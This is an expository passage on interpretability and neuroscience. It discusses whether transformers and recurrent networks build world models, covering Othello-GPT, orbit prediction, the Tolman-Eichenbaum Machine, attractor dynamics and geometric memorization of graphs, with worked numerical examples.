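A similar test on Othello gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on a few labelled games. A network that extrapolates from the board should give two move sequences the same label if they lead to the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on this, no better than the 0.71 of a network with no earlier training on Othello. It also did worse at telling different boards apart, and tended to group boards with the same legal moves.

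This result is compatible with the editing experiments, which show that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board to choose its next move. The labelling test shows only that further training on a new task doesn't necessarily make use of that representation. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) similarly argues that the interventions establish a representation with a role in prediction, but that calling it a world model doesn't establish any broader understanding.

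In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of the orbit result. The original transformer split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated starting vector, so it had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together, and it had only partly done so. In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training to make long predictions more stable.

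What the new models represented depended on how many past positions their context included. With 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$) but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the orbit's size and shape less well.

A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. For a small time step $\Delta t$,

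$$x_{t+1}\approx 2x_t-x_{t-1}+a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. Suppose a planet is at $(1,0)$ on a circular orbit of radius 1, was at $(0.980,-0.199)$ one step earlier, and has an acceleration of $(-1,0)$. With $\Delta t=0.2$, the formula gives $(0.980,0.199)$, which is correct to three decimals. The first two terms simply continue the motion in a straight line, so everything else in a good prediction has to come from the acceleration. A model that sees only two positions can hardly avoid computing it. The result shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but the researchers had to know which restriction would bring them out.

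The ellipse models also predicted more accurately over long periods. An ellipse models an undisturbed orbit well, but it doesn't help predict what happens if a passing star changes the planet's speed. The force law covers both cases. Anyone who claims that a network has a world model therefore needs to name the variables the network tracks and the changes it can handle.

### A memory addressed by position

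Othello-GPT retrieves earlier moves to compute a board. A network can also use a world model to compute an address, then retrieve what is stored there.

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which Whittington, Muller and colleagues described in 2020, works like this. It is a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. One part keeps a code for the current position and updates it after each movement. Another stores each observation together with the position code at that moment. The original version used Hebbian weights and retrieved observations with a Hopfield-like network. In *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation* (2021), Whittington, Warren and Behrens replaced this memory with attention:

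$$g_{t+1}=\sigma(g_tW_a),\qquad \hat{x}=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\,g\,G^T)\,X.$$

Here $g$ is the position code, $W_a$ is a learned matrix for the action $a$ (such as a step east), and $\sigma$ is an activation function. The rows of $G$ are the position codes of earlier moments, which serve as keys, and the rows of $X$ are the observations from those moments, which serve as values.

A hand-made code for the four corners of a square shows how the system can predict the result of a step it has never taken. The code has four numbers. A step east rotates the first two, as a pair, by 90 degrees, and a step west rotates them back. A step south rotates the last two in the same way, and a step north rotates them back.

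| Step | Position code | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| start | $(1,0,1,0)$ | lamp |
| east | $(0,1,1,0)$ | chair |
| south | $(0,1,0,1)$ | clock |
| west | $(1,0,0,1)$ | plant |
| north | $(1,0,1,0)$ | ? |

The walker has never taken the last step, from the plant to the lamp, in either direction, so a table of past steps would have no entry for "north from the plant". But the updated code equals the code of the starting corner. Its dot products with the four stored codes are 2, 1, 0 and 1, so with $\beta=5$ the softmax gives the lamp a weight of 0.987, and the system predicts the lamp.

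The observation came from memory, and the knowledge that the four steps close a loop came from the matrices. The real system learns these matrices by exploring many environments that share a layout but contain different objects, so it can immediately use them in a new environment. In the 2020 tests, predictions became accurate once the system had visited most of the places, even if it hadn't used all the connections between them. Some of the learned codes resembled the activity of grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations.

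A system can look things up and also model the world, as the transformer version of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine does. Its attention step, a Hopfield update followed by a readout, retrieves stored observations, and it predicts correctly on new routes because it has a model of the space. The deflationary argument about transformers wrongly assumes that a system that looks things up does not also model the world.

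The model covers only the layout, though. If the walker had never been to the fourth corner, the system could compute its address but would have nothing stored there. Also, the position codes in ordinary language models usually depend only on a token's place in the sequence, not on the events in the text. So the experiment shows that attention can work with a world model, not that it does so in a chatbot.

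### Rings and lines

A position code has to stay the same while nothing moves and change smoothly when something does. Giving each stored pattern its own attractor is poorly suited to this because each attractor pulls every nearby value to the same point. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative, the continuous attractor, whose stable states form an unbroken line or ring.

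Heading is the standard example of a ring. If each neuron in a network has a preferred direction, excites neurons with similar preferences and inhibits the rest, activity gathers into a single bump. If the connections are the same all the way round, the bump can rest anywhere on the ring, and its position represents the animal's heading. When the animal turns, signals from its movement push the bump along. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) observed such a bump in the brains of fruit flies. It followed the fly's heading and persisted in darkness.

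The geometry is the same as in the flat valleys of diffusion models. Noise that pushes the state off the ring dies out, but a change of heading remains, so the Jacobian has one eigenvalue equal to 1, for movement along the ring. No stable state has to be a copy of anything the animal has experienced.

Brains may use both kinds of attractor. Fakhoury and colleagues describe an experiment by Wills and colleagues (2005) in which rats got to know a square enclosure and a circular one. In most of the rats, hippocampal cells had a different pattern of activity for each. When the rats entered enclosures of intermediate shape, the activity switched abruptly from one pattern to the other, as if each new shape had retrieved the closest stored map. In a similar experiment, Leutgeb and colleagues (2005) found gradual changes instead.

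Line attractors can accumulate evidence. In *Reverse Engineering Recurrent Networks for Sentiment Classification Reveals Line Attractor Dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained recurrent networks to classify reviews of businesses and films as positive or negative. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and applies the same update after each. The researchers searched for states that barely changed when the input was neutral and found that they lay roughly along a line. Positive words moved the state one way along this line and negative words moved it the other way, so the network classified the review by the state's final position.

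The line was only approximate, so the tally faded slowly. If each neutral word multiplies the stored value by $\lambda$, then after 100 such words:

| $\lambda$ | Share of the value that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 90% |

A useful line attractor therefore needs an eigenvalue very close to 1, and the networks had learned such an eigenvalue. The same mechanism appeared in several types of recurrent network and on more than one dataset.

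These networks compute something that no single training review contains, and they do it for new reviews. But the line holds only one number, so a review that praises the food and criticizes the service can end at the same point as one that does the reverse. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that a word such as "not" also briefly changes how a network responds to the words after it. Even with this correction, a running score is still far from a model of what happened at the restaurant. A ring is limited in the same way, because it holds a heading but not the positions of the walls.

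### Memorized links that form a map

In the examples so far, stored items and structure were separate parts of a system, even where they worked together. *Deep Sequence Models Tend to Memorize Geometrically* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which they are hard to separate.

In one experiment, transformers were trained to memorize the links of a large graph in which many long arms extend from one central node. The training data also included the full paths from the centre to the ends of some arms. The models then had to produce the path to the end of an arm whose path was not in the training data. The first step is the hardest, because the model has to choose the right arm out of many. If it had stored the links as separate facts, it would have to trace the arm link by link from the far end back to the centre before producing the first token. Transformers are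 usually bad at learning such chains from examples of the final answer, yet these models succeeded.

The models succeeded because they had learned similar vectors for nodes on the same arm, even nodes that had never appeared together in a training example. A model can therefore choose the first step with a single comparison, by picking the neighbour of the centre whose vector is most similar to the target's.

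A chain of four nodes, A–B–C–D, shows how links can produce such a geometry. An associative memory could give each node a random vector and store the three links in a table of weights. The vectors for A and D would then contain no hint of how far apart the nodes are. Alternatively, we can give each node a number so that linked nodes differ as little as possible, while the numbers average to zero and their squares add up to one (otherwise they could all be zero). The solution is

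$$A=0.65,\quad B=0.27,\quad C=-0.27,\quad D=-0.65.$$

The numbers put the nodes in order and place A and D furthest apart, although no link mentions both.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues connect the learned vectors to solutions of this kind, which come from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. A geometry also emerged when the models trained only on individual links, with no paths to encourage it. The researchers could not explain this by network size, or by simplicity, since the geometry was sometimes more complex than a table. They trace it to gradient descent's tendency to learn the broadest patterns in a graph first, but they don't have a complete theory of why transformers favour the geometry.

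The models had memorized the links, and the way they stored them also encoded distances that no training example contained. This is a problem for any argument that a model contains nothing but its training data because it memorized that data. The path test works because those distances are correct for the graph as it was in training. If someone removed the link between B and C, the stored numbers would still place A and D on one continuous chain until further training changed them.
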